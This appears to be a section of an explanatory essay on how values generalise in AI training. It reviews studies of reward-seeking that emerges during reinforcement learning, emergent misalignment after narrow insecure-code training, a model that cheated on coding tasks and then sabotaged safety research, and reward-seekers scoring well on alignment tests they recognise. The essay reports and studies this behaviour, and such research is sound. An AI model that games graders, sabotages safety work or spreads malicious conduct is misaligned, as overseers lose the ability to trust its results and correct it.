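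Varying the training tasks is a good way to correct an AI that always runs to the right, because it removes shortcuts that depend on one setting, but it leaves shortcuts that work everywhere. Variety should also favour a sincere wish to do what the developers intend, as long as graders reliably reward that. An AI with this wish and an AI that seeks reward earn different scores only where the grader makes a mistake, and there the reward-seeker scores higher. On this reasoning, the accuracy of the graders matters at least as much as the variety of the tasks.

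In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely a model is to reason about reward before reinforcement learning starts, the more varied the training has to be before such reasoning takes over. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes how traits that are already common at the start can gain the most. In the example above, if the model had at first thought about its grader in only one answer in a thousand, the share after twenty rounds would have been under 4% instead of 91%. The traits a model has after pretraining could therefore have a large effect on the results of reinforcement learning.

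### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Reward-seeking is a motive that emerged unnoticed while developers were training models for something else. In other experiments, researchers deliberately taught a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then looked for changes in the rest of its behaviour.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. So the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code and applied it outside programming. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists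 several later studies with similar results, including one that used individually harmless biographical facts as training data.

Anthropic reported a more realistic case in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and found that it then misbehaved in other ways, such as by sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks reduced the wider misconduct. The model still cheated, but cheating no longer implied that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with such instructions still generalized in undesirable ways.

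These results show that reward alone doesn't determine which value a learner acquires. Models received the same reward for the same cheating, but the wider effects of the cheating depended on how the model understood what it was doing. Similarly, in Byrnes's theory of the brain, what a person comes to like depends on which thought was active when the reward arrived. Both results are also evidence against the idea that motives stay narrow while abilities spread, though the motives again spread in a direction no developer would want outside an experiment.

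Good conduct can also spread to situations that training didn't cover. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a model did better on several kinds of alignment test after reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. OpenAI didn't release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the effect with open models and their own data. They trained gpt-oss-20b for 100 steps, using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or about 51,000 answers. The model improved in subjects that its training hadn't covered and on general alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to play a bad character.

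Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data wasn't good enough to teach these newer models much, and that the models had less room to improve. This is evidence that learned values can generalize broadly in the intended direction, but not that they do so reliably.

Another reason for caution is that a reward-seeking model would also do well on alignment tests if it recognized them and could predict what graders would reward. Researchers could test whether the training taught truthfulness or just better predictions of what graders reward. They could give these models the invented documents from the o3 experiment and see whether the models stay honest when they believe honesty will reduce their reward.

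### What models take from human text

Pretraining data also contains a great deal of text about AI, including stories in which AI turns against people. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect of such text by pretraining models on different mixtures of it. Models behaved worse when trained on more text about badly behaved AI and better when trained on more text about well-behaved AI. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. Descriptions of good behaviour therefore led to some good behaviour, which is generalization in the intended direction. It is less clear how far this generalization extends, because OpenAI found that the benefits of similar training faded as situations became less like the training data.

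In a smaller example, the early version of o3 kept more promises after reading thousands of documents that discussed honesty, although nobody had rewarded it for keeping them. A person can read about honesty for years without becoming more honest, so this result fits Byrnes's claim that models turn text into behaviour more directly than people do.

Training on human text also limits what language models can reveal about human values. The people who wrote the text got angry when someone cheated them and felt ashamed when they did wrong. If those reactions depend on innate drives, a language model has inherited some of the drives' effects without the drives. A model that treats users fairly is therefore no evidence that fairness can develop without social drives. Testing that would require a learner that had never seen human text. The AI that ran past the coin was such a learner and showed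 no sign of valuing fairness, but nothing in its game could have taught it to.

These experiments bear only on whether learned values are flexible, and the o3 and emergent misalignment results suggest that they can be, at least in language models. The experiments can't show whether innate knowledge is narrow, because a language model has no equivalent of the mouse's detector for an expanding dark shape.

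What researchers have measured may not be a value in the sense of a lasting preference. Højmark and colleagues allow that a model could reason about graders in programming tasks, which resemble its training, and rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation. A motive active only in situations that resemble training would be more like one of Pope and Turner's shards than a general wish for approval. Only one task in the o3 experiments, about falsified reports, went beyond coding, which is too little to distinguish the two. The same method would work for ordinary conversation, using preferences about tone or length instead of code.
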